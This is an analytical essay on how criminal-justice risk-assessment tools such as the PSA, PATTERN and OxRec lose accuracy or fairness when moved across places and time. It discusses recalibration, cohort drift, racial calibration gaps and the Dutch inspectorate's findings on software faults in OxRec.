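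A shift can also break a correlation the model relied on. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of a model that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them and then fails on a cow at the beach. A model of court rulings might similarly rely on the name of a lower court and then fail after that court's judges retire. Their method trains on several environments, which for a court could be districts or years, and looks for features that predict the outcome in the same way in all of them. In one test, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the answer in training but usually indicated the wrong answer in testing. An ordinary model got about 17% of the test answers right and theirs got about 67%, where guessing would get 50%.

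In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) address models whose error rates differ between settings. Applied to courts, a model with a 10% error rate in one court and 20% in another could reach 30% in a third that differs even more. Their method penalises such differences during training, in the hope that a model with similar error rates in all the known courts will do about as well in an unknown one.

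### Limit or end the use of predictions

Some critics see distribution shift as one of several reasons not to base decisions about people on forecasts. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide about that person based on the prediction. It tests seven objections against eight such systems, from fields including criminal justice, child welfare and medicine, and finds that every objection applies to every system. One objection is that the training data rarely match the people a system is used on. Another is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. For instance, a judge with a forecast that someone will miss court still has to work out whether the best response is jail, a phone call or a lift to the courthouse.

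Wang, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that developers cannot easily remove these flaws by redesigning a system. They would treat any such system as illegitimate by default and place the burden on its developer to justify why using it is not harmful. They provide a list of critical questions to help people challenge a particular tool.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on that paper, later wrote an article on legal AI with Henderson. They argue that prediction works where the processes are known and stable and the relevant information is available, as in the physical sciences. A risk tool has a few facts about someone's record and cannot take account of their intentions or their attempts to get help. Most defendants whom these tools rate as high risk for violent crime do not reoffend. They also criticise vendors who promise full automation and then, when a tool performs badly, point to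 fine print that says nobody should rely on it alone.

They would not ban all AI from courts. They approve of tools for small, checkable tasks, such as a model at the US Social Security Administration that flags a draft decision if it fails to address a medical claim. They would also let lawyers use a well-tested ruling model to find common errors in their briefs, but they would not let such a model recommend a decision to a judge.

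In *Danger Ahead*, an article on American bail reform, Koepke and Robinson (2018) raise the objection most relevant to distribution shift. They use the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts from models trained on data from an older bail system. For example, a tool may still assign the old, higher risk after a court starts sending text reminders about court dates. Judges who trust it may jail people whom the reform has made safe to release. Those people then cannot show that the estimate was wrong, so the error is hard to detect from the court's own records.

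This gives courts a reason to expect shift just when they adopt a tool, since many adopt one as part of a reform. Koepke and Robinson think reformers should focus on other measures instead. Where a court does use a tool, they want the court to gather recent local data and keep updating the model, a position close to that of Wang, Han and colleagues. The error could also be in the opposite direction in some places, because a reform may release people whom the old system always held, and the old records contain no outcomes for them.

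Other critics go further. In 2019 a group of experts signed a statement calling the technical problems of pretrial risk assessment impossible to resolve and recommending other reforms. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Flawed*, they argued that tools built on arrest and conviction histories label people of colour as dangerous too often, and that defining risk to include missed payments can increase detention.

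### What judges do without a tool

Without a tool, a judge still has to decide whom to release. Sarah Desmarais, Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin made this point in Law360 in a reply to critics, *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*. American jails hold at least half a million people awaiting trial on any given day, many of them because they cannot afford bail. The three argue that few critics have offered an alternative. Rudin also co-wrote the Kentucky and Florida study, which cites a long line of research finding that statistical models predict more reliably than human intuition. Fazel and colleagues add that human decisions may be more biased than a tool's, and harder to inspect.

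The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* summarises a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues that estimates the possible gain. They trained a model on five years of arrests in New York City and used it to make the bail decisions in place of the judges. Its decisions could have reduced the number of people jailed before trial by 40% without any change in crime. However, the researchers could not observe how the people whom judges had jailed would have behaved on release. The simulation also removes the judge entirely, which courts are very unlikely to do.

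By contrast, Dressel and Farid found that untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which was right about 65% of the time. Fazel and colleagues object that the study scored predictions as yes or no, whereas most tools give a probability. Even so, the result makes it harder to assume that a commercial tool beats human judgement.

In practice the choice is whether to give judges a score, and a score can change their decisions in ways its developers did not intend. Kentucky adopted the PSA in 2013 to reduce pretrial detention. Megan Stevenson found that release rates then rose more in largely white rural areas than in more diverse ones, which widened the statewide racial gap. Wang, Han and colleagues note that Black and white defendants within the same county saw similar increases. In Santa Cruz County, California, judges followed 84% of the tool's recommendations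 to detain but only 47% of its recommendations to release.

Judges may also respond to risk scores differently depending on how well off a defendant is, which better predictions would not by themselves fix. In an experiment by Skeem and colleagues, more than 300 judges read descriptions of defendants who differed only in how well off they were, with or without a risk score. The Appeal reports that the score made judges 15 percentage points less likely to jail an affluent defendant and 15 points more likely to jail a poor one.

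An agency that gives up a tool can still use a structured procedure instead of relying on intuition alone. Dutch probation paused its use of OxRec on 12 February 2026, and its staff went on advising courts with a structured questionnaire about each person's circumstances. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) mentions review by a colleague as a possible extra safeguard. A fair test of a tool would compare it with this kind of structured procedure.

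### Where the views part

Supporters of recalibration and supporters of retraining disagree about whether correcting a tool's average prediction is enough. It is enough if a new place has a different reoffending rate but the same facts matter as much as before. It fails in a case like the town with the new bus, where one fact stops predicting reoffending for one group. A court could test whether recalibration is enough by recalibrating one copy of its tool, retraining another, and comparing their results for each group on later cases.

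It is unclear how well robust training would work on court records. In the coloured-digit test, the researchers knew which cue was false because they had planted it. In court records, a district's name may be a misleading cue, or it may reflect a real difference in local practice that a good model should use. Group DRO also needs someone to name the groups in advance, and a new law may divide people by a characteristic that nobody recorded. These methods' inventors tested them on pictures and general text, so it takes separate tests on real court data to show whether they beat ordinary training there.

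Updating may also be too slow. Developers of a tool that predicts reoffending over two years must wait two years for complete outcomes on people released today, while an amended statute can apply overnight. Checking a tool takes time too. Policy Research began its Pennington County study in 2023, and the study's latest cases dated from 2021. The Dutch justice inspectorate, whose criticism led to the pause, wants probation to validate its tools periodically and retrain systems such as OxRec. Retraining helps only if the changes come slowly enough for the new model to be useful by the time it is ready.

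Researchers agree about testing more than the dispute might suggest. Fazel and colleagues put great weight on validation with new people, but they too say it should lead to studies of costs, harms and whether the tool reduces crime. They note that such trials are much rarer in prisons and probation than in mental health care. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluations to cover a tool's effects on society as well as its technical performance. But trials that measure these effects take years, and courts have to decide whom to release in the meantime.

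In a county with 32 violent reoffenders on file, a local study may be unable to show whether a violence score works. The decision then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Someone who compares the tool with error-prone judges could reasonably keep it based on larger studies elsewhere. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues would want the county to stop using the score until its developer had justified it.

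## Is correcting the average risk enough?

Recalibration works well when a tool's risk estimates have become too high or too low for everyone. It cannot fix a tool that has started to rank the wrong people as highest risk, and it may leave some groups with worse estimates than others. How much a court can rely on recalibration depends on which errors appear when a tool moves to a new county or stays in use for a decade.

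### The arithmetic of recalibration

If a tool gives someone a risk of p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of those odds. A risk of 50% has a logit of 0, and lower risks have negative logits. The corrected risk, p′, comes from

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p).

An analyst estimates a and b by logistic regression on past local cases, as researchers did with OxRec in the Netherlands. Estimating only two numbers takes far fewer cases than building a tool.

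The simplest version, intercept-only correction, fixes b at 1 and adjusts only a until the number of outcomes the tool predicts equals the number that occurred. Adding a to the logit multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount, eᵃ, which is enough to correct every estimate under strict label shift. In the text-reminder example, missed hearings fell from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100, so the overall odds fell from 0.25 to 0.111, a ratio of 0.444, which makes a = −0.81. For a defendant with an earlier missed hearing, the odds fall from 0.75 to 0.33 and the risk from 43% to 25%, matching the result from Bayes' rule. The same adjustment lowers the risk for a defendant without an earlier missed hearing from 11% to 5%, which is also correct.

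The slope, b, spreads the estimates out or pulls them together. With a at 0 and b at 0.5, a risk of 10% becomes 25% and a risk of 90% becomes 75%. A slope below 1 helps when a tool's low estimates are too low and its high estimates are too high.

As long as b is positive, a person with a higher p always gets a higher p′. The AUC depends only on the order of people's scores, so it doesn't change. If moving a tool lowers its AUC, no choice of a and positive b can recover the loss. This assumes that everyone gets the same a and b. Separate corrections for men and women would preserve the order within each sex, but could move a woman from above a man to below him.

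The formula also preserves the relative weights of the facts in a tool built by logistic regression. The tool's logit is a weighted sum of those facts, so multiplying it by b multiplies every weight by b. If a missed hearing counted for twice as much as a pending charge before recalibration, it still does afterwards.

### When the whole level is wrong

In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) measured how far risk models can drift in about a decade. They used data on 1,057 people from a survey that began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of Chicago's children. They trained models on participants born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the same models to participants born in the mid-1990s.

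One model used six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. The other started from 35 facts and used lasso regression, which shrinks the weights of facts that add little.

| | Six-factor model | 35-fact model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, born 1979–1988 | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, born mid-1990s | 0.669 | 0.712 |
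| Calibration slope, born 1979–1988 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, born mid-1990s | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction, born mid-1990s | 89% | 56% |

The researchers calculated the calibration slope by fitting a straight line through zero to predicted risks and actual arrests. A slope of 1 means that predictions match arrests on average. A slope of 0.53 means that police arrested about 21 of every 100 people the model gave a 40% risk. Since 1 / 0.53 is 1.89, the estimates were 89% too high. This slope compares probabilities, so it is not the b in the recalibration formula, which multiplies log-odds.

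Most of the overprediction seems to come from a baseline that was too high. When the researchers retrained the six-factor model on the younger group, its intercept fell from −0.770 to −1.696. With all other weights unchanged, this would multiply the odds of arrest by 0.40 and reduce a 40% risk to 21%, the same reduction that a slope of 0.53 implies. The match is rough because other weights also changed. Still, recalibrating the old model on some of the younger people would probably have removed most of the overprediction.

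Criminal records, which court tools rely on heavily, helped only a little to keep the models up to date in Chicago. When Montana and colleagues added arrests at 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the slopes were 0.60 and 0.74, so the models still overpredicted by 67% and 35%. Leaving out drug arrests made almost no difference to the main results, so less drug policing cannot fully explain them. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the difference between the generations about equally to changes in behaviour and enforcement.

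These figures don't carry over directly to defendants. The study predicts arrest in a general sample of young people over as many as eight years, not reoffending by people already arrested. A pretrial tool makes predictions for a few months ahead. In the New Mexico study of the PSA, released defendants spent an average of 114 days in the community before their cases closed. The direction of the error could also differ elsewhere. Arrests in Chicago fell for most of the period, and a tool trained on a decade with few arrests would understate risk if arrests then rose.

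The same PSA score can also correspond to different levels of risk in different places. In *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, DeMichele, Silver and colleagues calculated PSA scores for 26,336 people whom three unnamed American counties released in 2017 and 2018. None of the counties used the PSA at the time, so the scores could not have influenced the judges. White men in County 3 had an average new-arrest score of 3.43, far above the 2.10 for white men in County 1. Yet police arrested only 17% of the white men in County 3 before their cases ended, compared with 21% in County 1. Cases may have lasted longer in County 1, giving people more time to be arrested again, but a judge who assumed that a given score meant the same risk in both counties would have been badly wrong.

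The two New Mexico districts differed in a similar way. The PSA ranked defendants about equally well in both, but their appearance rates were far apart. A local intercept is the right correction for a gap like that, and it is easy to add.

### When some facts start to matter more than others

In Chicago, the weights changed along with the average risk. The table compares the weights of the six-factor model trained on each generation. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true weight had stayed the same.

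| Fact | Weight, born 1979–1988 | Weight, born mid-1990s | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 | 0.841 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| Family poverty | 0.209 | −0.112 | 0.074 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 | 0.007 |
| Caregiver a first-generation immigrant | −0.498 | 0.453 | 0.001 |

Being male and having low self-control each predicted arrest about as strongly in both generations. Having a single caregiver came to matter much more, and having an immigrant caregiver went from lowering the estimate (−0.498) to raising it (0.453). No single b can reverse that weight while leaving the weight for being male almost unchanged. Which weights changed depended partly on the other facts in the model, so the table doesn't reliably show what causes arrest, but it is good evidence that the old weights no longer fitted.

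The changes affected who counted as high risk. Montana and colleagues ranked the younger participants twice, once with a model trained on the older generation and once with a model trained on their own. Across eight combinations of method and facts, the two rankings shared an average of 53% of the people in the riskiest quarter, compared with the 25% expected by chance. When they ranked the older participants using different methods and sets of facts, the overlap was between 65% and 98%. They concluded that the change of generation had caused the disagreement.

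That comparison probably overstates the effect. The models compared within the older generation were all trained on data from the same people, while those compared across generations were trained on data from different people. Even two small samples from the same generation would produce somewhat different lists. The lowest overlap, 44%, came from ordinary regression on all 35 facts, which easily picks up noise in a small sample. The highest, 64%, came from the lasso, which resists noise. The lasso's AUC fell by less than two points from one generation to the next, so it kept much of its ranking ability.

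Robert Sampson, who worked on the study, summarized its findings for general readers in a 2026 article in Vital City, a New York policy journal. Drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and by age 20, people born in the mid-1990s had half the arrest rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s. Sampson does not want to abandon prediction. He calls updates the minimum, noting that New York City used a pretrial tool unchanged for nearly two decades. But he argues that "updating alone cannot solve the problem", and wants models that also account for how the weights change from one generation to the next. This would be hard, because such a model would have to forecast the next change from earlier ones, and as Montana and colleagues point out, social changes can be abrupt and work in opposite directions.

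The Kentucky and Florida study by Wang, Han and colleagues comes closer to what courts do, because it used pretrial records and counted new charges that led to a conviction. Models moved between Kentucky and Broward County lost 3.5 to 6.0 points of AUC in one direction and 4.6 to 12.0 points in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Recalibration could not have recovered any of this loss. A 12-point drop would lower a respectable AUC of 72 to 60.

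Age probably accounts for some of the loss, since nearly all the simplest Florida models used it and none of the simplest Kentucky models did, although it was available to them. Age may still have predicted something in Kentucky, because a model limited to a handful of facts will omit one that overlaps with the others. But a Florida model used in Kentucky would still assign points for age.

This test is harsher than the one a broad tool faces, because each model was trained on data from a single place and could easily have picked up local quirks. The PSA drew on data from hundreds of jurisdictions, so it should lose less accuracy when used in a new one, but it may never fit any one place especially well. Wang, Han and colleagues found that several of their locally trained models, including ones simple enough to print as a table, predicted better than the PSA or COMPAS.

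Advancing Pretrial cites the PSA's consistent results across validation studies as a reason for confidence in it. Higher scores do nearly always go with worse outcomes, but how much worse varies a lot. DeMichele and colleagues studied three counties and found that each extra point on the missed-court scale multiplied the odds of missing court by 1.34 in County 1, 1.14 in County 2 and 1.48 in County 3. In log-odds, a point was worth almost three times as much in County 3 as in County 2. Correcting only the intercept would not be enough for both counties, but adjusting the slope as well would give each county calibrated estimates.

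Calibrated risk estimates are not always useful to a judge. On those figures, the recalibrated risk of missing court would run from about 10% at score 1 to 44% at score 6 in County 3, but only from about 26% to 41% in County 2. The AUC in County 2 was 0.555, barely better than guessing, so a judge there would still learn little from the score. Part of the reason could be that its defendants were more alike than those elsewhere, which makes them harder to rank with any tool. Pennington County in South Dakota may be in a similar position. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) advised the county to limit its use of the missed-court scores when deciding what services to provide, and to repeat the validation with a more representative sample.

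### Errors that differ by race and sex

A correction fitted to everyone together can be right on average but wrong for each group. In Chicago, the six-factor model's calibration slopes for the younger generation were 0.45 for white and other participants, 0.49 for Latino participants and 0.60 for Black participants. The model overpredicted arrests by about 122%, 104% and 67% respectively, so its proportional error was smallest for Black participants. Sampson reports that arrest rates fell most among the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youths. These findings are compatible because a group with a higher starting rate can have a larger fall in percentage points but a smaller proportional fall.

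If an agency had multiplied every estimate by 0.53, the slope for the whole younger generation, its estimates would still have been 18% too high for white and other participants and 8% too high for Latino participants, and would have become 12% too low for Black participants. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the three groups had only 242, 424 and 386 members across both generations, and each slope was estimated from only part of its group. But all three slopes were well below 1, so the overprediction was not confined to one race.

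The PSA results are mostly reassuring about ranking. DeMichele and colleagues compared AUCs between groups defined by race and sex, and found only one difference that passed their strict test of significance. In County 1, the missed-court scale had an AUC of 0.685 for white women and 0.603 for Black men. Severson and colleagues reported AUCs for missed hearings in New Mexico of 0.730 for women and 0.703 for men. For *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson examined 22,387 felony cases in the state's most populous county. They found similar performance across racial groups for missed hearings and new arrests, but the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants.

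A score can have similar AUCs across groups even when the same score corresponds to different levels of risk in each group. DeMichele and colleagues found that in County 1, each extra point on the new-arrest scale raised the odds of a new arrest by less for Black men than for white men. Their estimates imply that at score 1, a Black man's odds of a new arrest were about 1.5 times those of a white man with the same score. The odds were equal at around score 3, and at score 6 the Black man's odds were only 0.56 times as high. Relative to white men's risk, the score therefore understated Black men's risk at the bottom of the scale and overstated it at the top, where judges are most likely to consider detention. A separate intercept for Black men could not correct both errors, because it would shift their estimated risk in the same direction at every score.

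The researchers found no such pattern in the other two counties and concluded that their results support the PSA. However, those counties provide weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, because they supplied only 717 and 226 Black men, compared with 12,393 in County 1. Those samples are too small to detect any but a large difference at the strict threshold. The missed-court scale did no better than guessing for white women in County 2, although this result missed the threshold. Its AUC was 0.500, and an extra point raised their odds of missing court by less than 1%. Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the PSA, funded the study, but the researchers had no part in developing the tool.

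The largest recent check by race and sex is of PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which the US Bureau of Prisons uses to help decide how quickly federal prisoners can earn credit towards early release. PATTERN adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history and completed programmes. Prisoners it rates as minimum or low risk can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of programming, while others can earn 10. The latest version, 1.3, dates from 2022, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

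The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. It counted a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years as reoffending. The AUCs for the tool, PATTERN, ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 across its four scales. This was little changed from the 2021 review, for which the National Institute of Corrections gives a range of 0.75 to 0.79.

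The table shows results for general reoffending. The gap is the difference in risk, in percentage points, between members of a group and white people of the same sex with the same score. A negative gap means that PATTERN overstates the group's risk relative to white people's.

| Group | AUC, men | Gap, men | AUC, women | Gap, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.799 | – | 0.775 | – |
| Black | 0.753 | −6.6 | 0.783 | −7.9 |
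| Hispanic | 0.768 | −4.3 | 0.759 | −4.4 |
| Asian | 0.860 | −9.3 | 0.860 | −9.9 |
| Native American | 0.734 | +12.5 | 0.732 | +11.1 |

The sample included only 96 Asian women, so their gap could be due to chance. But the gap for Black women had grown from 6.9 points among people released a year earlier. The gap for Black men had also widened, while the gap for Hispanic men had shrunk from about 6 points. An auditor who looked only at the overall AUC would have missed these gaps and how they changed.

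These gaps are mostly about the same all along the scale, so they are errors in each group's overall level of risk. Based on these figures, at a score where half of white men reoffend, about 42% of Black men and 66% of Native American men would. A single new intercept would move all three estimates in the same direction. Separate intercepts for each group would fix the general scale, but they would give prisoners with identical records different scores because of their race, which an American government agency would find very hard to defend. The intercepts would also have to differ between the general and violence scales, because PATTERN's violence scale understates Black men's risk relative to white men's by 4.9 points.

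These errors affect who can earn the extra credit. Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN put 41% of Black men and 19% of white men in its higher-risk grouping. Black men's higher reoffending rate, 50% against 43%, explains some of this gap, as Chouldechova's formula predicts. But the rating was also less reliable for Black men: 66% of those rated higher-risk reoffended, compared with 72% of white men with that rating. If the rating had been equally reliable for both groups, and the tool had missed the same share of Black reoffenders as before, the formula gives a higher-risk rate of about 30%, instead of 41%, for Black men who did not reoffend.

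Distribution shift explains only part of PATTERN's problem. The National Institute of Justice notes that changes in arrest rates may have influenced the gaps, but the tool already overstated Black women's risk in the data its developers used to build and first test it. Counting arrests as the outcome may also contribute to the problem. The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions.

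Another approach is to change the weights. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, who all work on the PATTERN reviews, trained a model to minimise

prediction error + λ × F,

where F measures how far the link between score and reoffending differs by race, and λ sets how much that counts. Race enters the penalty but not the score, so two people with the same record get the same estimate. They also required that a more serious criminal history never lower the score and that taking part in programmes never raise it. Calibration within racial groups improved, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. Pushing λ much higher would eventually give everyone the same estimate, which is perfectly even and useless. Recalibration could not have achieved this improvement without using race, because it keeps the old balance between the facts.

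Few courts have the data to find out whether they need new weights. Wang, Han and colleagues checked fairness only within Kentucky. Their readable models were roughly calibrated there for Black and white people and for men and women, but the PSA's new-arrest score was poorly calibrated at its higher values. They did not measure whether predictions lost more accuracy for one group than for another between Kentucky and Florida. In New Mexico's 2025 study, researchers could not test the PSA by race because 64.6% of the cases had no record of race or ethnicity. They also left out four of six districts because of unreliable jail records. A court with records like these can still fit a new a and b for its defendants as a whole, but it cannot tell which of them the correction makes worse off.

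## What happened when Dutch probation used a Swedish risk tool

Dutch probation did most of what supporters of recalibration ask for. It chose OxRec, a Swedish tool built on a large national sample, had the developers test it on Dutch records, and in 2018 began using a version corrected for Dutch reoffending rates. In 2025 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the tool's code, documents and daily use. The inspectors concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026) that probation had never applied OxRec correctly. Some of the errors came from moving the tool to a new country, and others were programming mistakes unrelated to the move.

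### From Swedish prisons to Dutch courts

Researchers at Oxford University developed OxRec from the records of 37,100 people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, which weights each fact about a person by how strongly it is linked to whether and how soon people reoffend. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from a person's total, and drug misuse adds 0.4117. A formula converts the total into a chance of reoffending within one or two years. The Dutch version rates a person's risk of any new offence as low below 30%, medium from 30% to 50%, and high above 50%. For violent offences, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%.

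Dutch probation used OxRec on a much wider group: prisoners, people sentenced without prison, and suspects not yet convicted. Staff worked through a questionnaire about matters such as housing, money and addiction, then filled in OxRec, and the software immediately prompted them to enter their own assessment. They did this about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The score went automatically into the report for the prosecutor or judge, and the inspectors found 97 published rulings that mention it.

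Staff could depart from the score if they gave reasons, but their verdict matched it in 78% of cases. This doesn't prove that the score influenced them, since an accurate tool and a competent officer would often agree. However, a training podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. An earlier study by VU Amsterdam had found that the OxRec score and a person's criminal history influenced the verdict most, and that the score was the strongest influence on verdicts about violence. An error in the score could therefore have changed the advice a judge read.

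### The test on Dutch records

The Dutch probation service asked the developers to test OxRec before its launch. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) took risk assessments of 15,401 people, made in 2011 and 2012, and looked up their convictions over the following two years.

| | Swedish prisoners | Dutch prisoners | Dutch people not in prison |
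|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier violent crime | 53% | 67% | 49% |
| Drug misuse | 23% | 30% | 16% |
| Median age | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Violent reoffending | 21% | 16% | 11% |
| Any reoffending | 59% | 44% | 28% |
| AUC, violent reoffending | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The Dutch prisoners were younger than the Swedish ones, and more of them had a history of violence or drug misuse. OxRec treats all of these as raising risk, yet fewer of the Dutch prisoners reoffended. A different mix of people cannot explain the lower rate, so people with the same risk factors were probably less likely to be reconvicted in the Netherlands. Police and courts there may have been less likely to catch and convict people, or people may have behaved differently. Reoffending rates vary a great deal between countries. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, 43% of 1,770 people reoffended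 within two years.

Without a correction, OxRec greatly overestimated risk for the Dutch, above all for those who had not been in prison. The researchers had planned their repairs in advance. They would first reset the baseline, then if necessary multiply all the weights by a single number, and estimate each weight afresh only as a last resort. They stopped after the second step because the predicted totals then matched the real ones. For any new offence within two years, the Dutch formulas are

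prisoners: risk = 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × total)

others: risk = 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × total).

Each formula has its own baseline and its own multiplier, so the inspectors are not quite right that the adjustment lowers everyone's risk in the same way. Because the multipliers are below 1, differences between people affect their scores less than they did in Sweden. Drug misuse added 0.41 to a Swedish prisoner's total for violence, but in effect it adds 0.31 for a Dutch prisoner and 0.28 for a Dutch person outside prison. The relative sizes of the weights are still the Swedish ones.

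The corrected tool was as weak as before at ranking prisoners by risk. (The inspectors give the Swedish AUC as 0.75, which makes little difference.) Of the Dutch prisoners it gave a more than 50% chance of any new offence, 60% reoffended, but half of all the prisoners who reoffended had been rated at 50% or below.

In their 2022 article on the tool, Fazel and colleagues said the Dutch AUC was probably a lower bound. Working from old records, they had to use stand-ins for some facts, such as a note that someone was "drinking a lot" in place of a diagnosis, and they expected probation staff to collect better data. Nobody checked whether this happened, and probation ran no later validation. The inspectors found that 11 of the 13 facts were defined differently than in Sweden. In Sweden, a person counted as employed after at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch staff also counted volunteering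 and looking after children, so the tool gave a parent at home a weight that researchers had estimated for paid workers.

Fazel and colleagues acknowledged that recalibration is not always enough, but they did not re-estimate the weights to see whether a Dutch tool would have been better, because their aim was to validate the existing one. They had enough data for retraining. About 1,450 of the prisoners and 700 of the others committed new violent offences, almost nine times the 240 needed to build and test a tool of this size under the developers' own rule of thumb. The usual argument for borrowing a tool, a shortage of local data, therefore did not apply. Retraining might still have improved the AUC only slightly, as the English comparison suggests, but it would have fitted the weights to the Dutch definitions.

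### Two missing facts and two suspect ones

The original OxRec included severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch records did not contain this information, so the developers treated the condition as absent for everyone. Probation's software also gave staff no way to enter it, though they could still record other mental health problems. Since severe mental illness raises the estimate, the tool understated the risk of people who had it. An overall calibration check would barely show this error, because only 3% of the Swedish prisoners had such an illness. Fazel and colleagues mark the condition as missing only from the violence formulas, which suggests that the general score may never have used it.

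The probation service left out migration background because treating people differently by ethnicity would conflict with the Dutch constitution. The developers instead gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The inspectors accept this method for testing a tool on a whole population but object to using it on individuals, because each person either has a migration background or does not.

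Leaving out ethnicity gave people with a migration background slightly higher risk estimates than the original tool would have, because in the Swedish data such a background slightly lowered the estimate once the other facts were taken into account. If the Dutch tool used the full Swedish weight, a prisoner it now gives a 44% chance of any new offence would get about 42% with a migration background and 45% without.

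Two inputs that stayed in the tool, neighbourhood score and income, may add to this disadvantage. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that a neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both inputs likely stand-ins for race or nationality. It accepts them only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions, but probation had never tested OxRec without them.

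The developers say in their defence that neighbourhood matters very little. Fazel and colleagues report that each step up a ten-step deprivation scale multiplies the rate of reoffending by only 1.03. The nine steps from the least to the most deprived areas multiply it by about 1.3, before the Dutch correction shrinks the effect. Probation has estimated that the neighbourhood score moves a prediction by 0 to 2 percentage points on average. But the inspectors point out that if the effect is this small, the score probably doesn't improve the tool enough to meet the institute's condition. The effect of income is unknown.

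Fazel and colleagues also argue that minorities make up a large part of the Dutch sample, so any systematic overestimate of their risk should have shown up in the overall calibration plots. The plots could have missed it, because errors for different groups can cancel out in the total, as they did for groups A and B. Fazel and colleagues acknowledge that a separate check by ethnicity would settle the question, but their Dutch data did not record migration background.

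### Three faults in the software

The inspectors found three programming mistakes, all present since 2018. The most serious was that the software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. The second was that it classed anyone held for less than six months as a non-prisoner. For these people the two mistakes cancelled out, so they got the right formula. The third was a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug misuse in the general score, which lowers a 44% estimate by less than two percentage points.

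The table uses the published formulas to calculate the effect of the swap. It starts from each Dutch group's average rate of any reoffending and omits the weights for sentence length, which only the prisoners' formula uses.

| | Correct formula | Probation's software | Share of the 2011–2012 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held six months or more | 44% | 35% | 13% |
| Held less than six months | 44% | 44% | 45% |
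| Not in prison | 28% | 35% | 41% |

The swap erased a 16-point difference between two average people, one held for a year and the other never imprisoned, and moved the second from low to medium risk. Actual outcomes for such groups still differ. According to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026), nearly half of Dutch former prisoners come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people who did community service or were under probation supervision.

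The swap would not have shown up in the AUC for people who had not been in prison, because the wrong formula ranked them in the same order as the correct one. A calibration check on recent cases would have exposed the problem, and so would running a few test cases through the software and comparing the results with the published formulas. The inspectors found it by reading the program's code, design documents and version history.

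### What the 21% measures

The inspection's best-known finding is that OxRec gave the wrong risk category for general reoffending in 21% of cases. To calculate this figure, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They computed the risk for each combination twice, first as probation's software did and then with the correct Dutch formulas and both missing facts restored.

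| Probation's software compared with the intended version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average understatement | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average overstatement | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The violence scores changed less because the two formulas for violence are more alike. In both columns, "too low" means lower than the score from the intended version of OxRec. The inspectors did not compare either version with actual reoffending, so the 21% is not the share of people whose reoffending the tool got wrong. Even the intended version ranks Dutch people by risk only moderately well.

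The simulation combines the effects of the software faults and the two missing facts in a single figure, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Part of the 21% would remain even if the Dutch version had been programmed without faults, because the inspectors' "correct" calculation includes migration background, which probation had deliberately left out. The simulation also does not measure the effects of old Swedish data or changed definitions, since both calculations use the same Swedish weights and the same answers. It therefore provides very little evidence about distribution shift, and the 2019 validation is still the best evidence on that question.

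The percentages also describe combinations of answers rather than people, and the inspectors do not mention weighting the combinations by how common they are. In a complete list, half the combinations include severe mental illness, which 3% of the Swedish prisoners had. Half also describe women, who made up 6% of the Dutch prisoners and 12% of the others.

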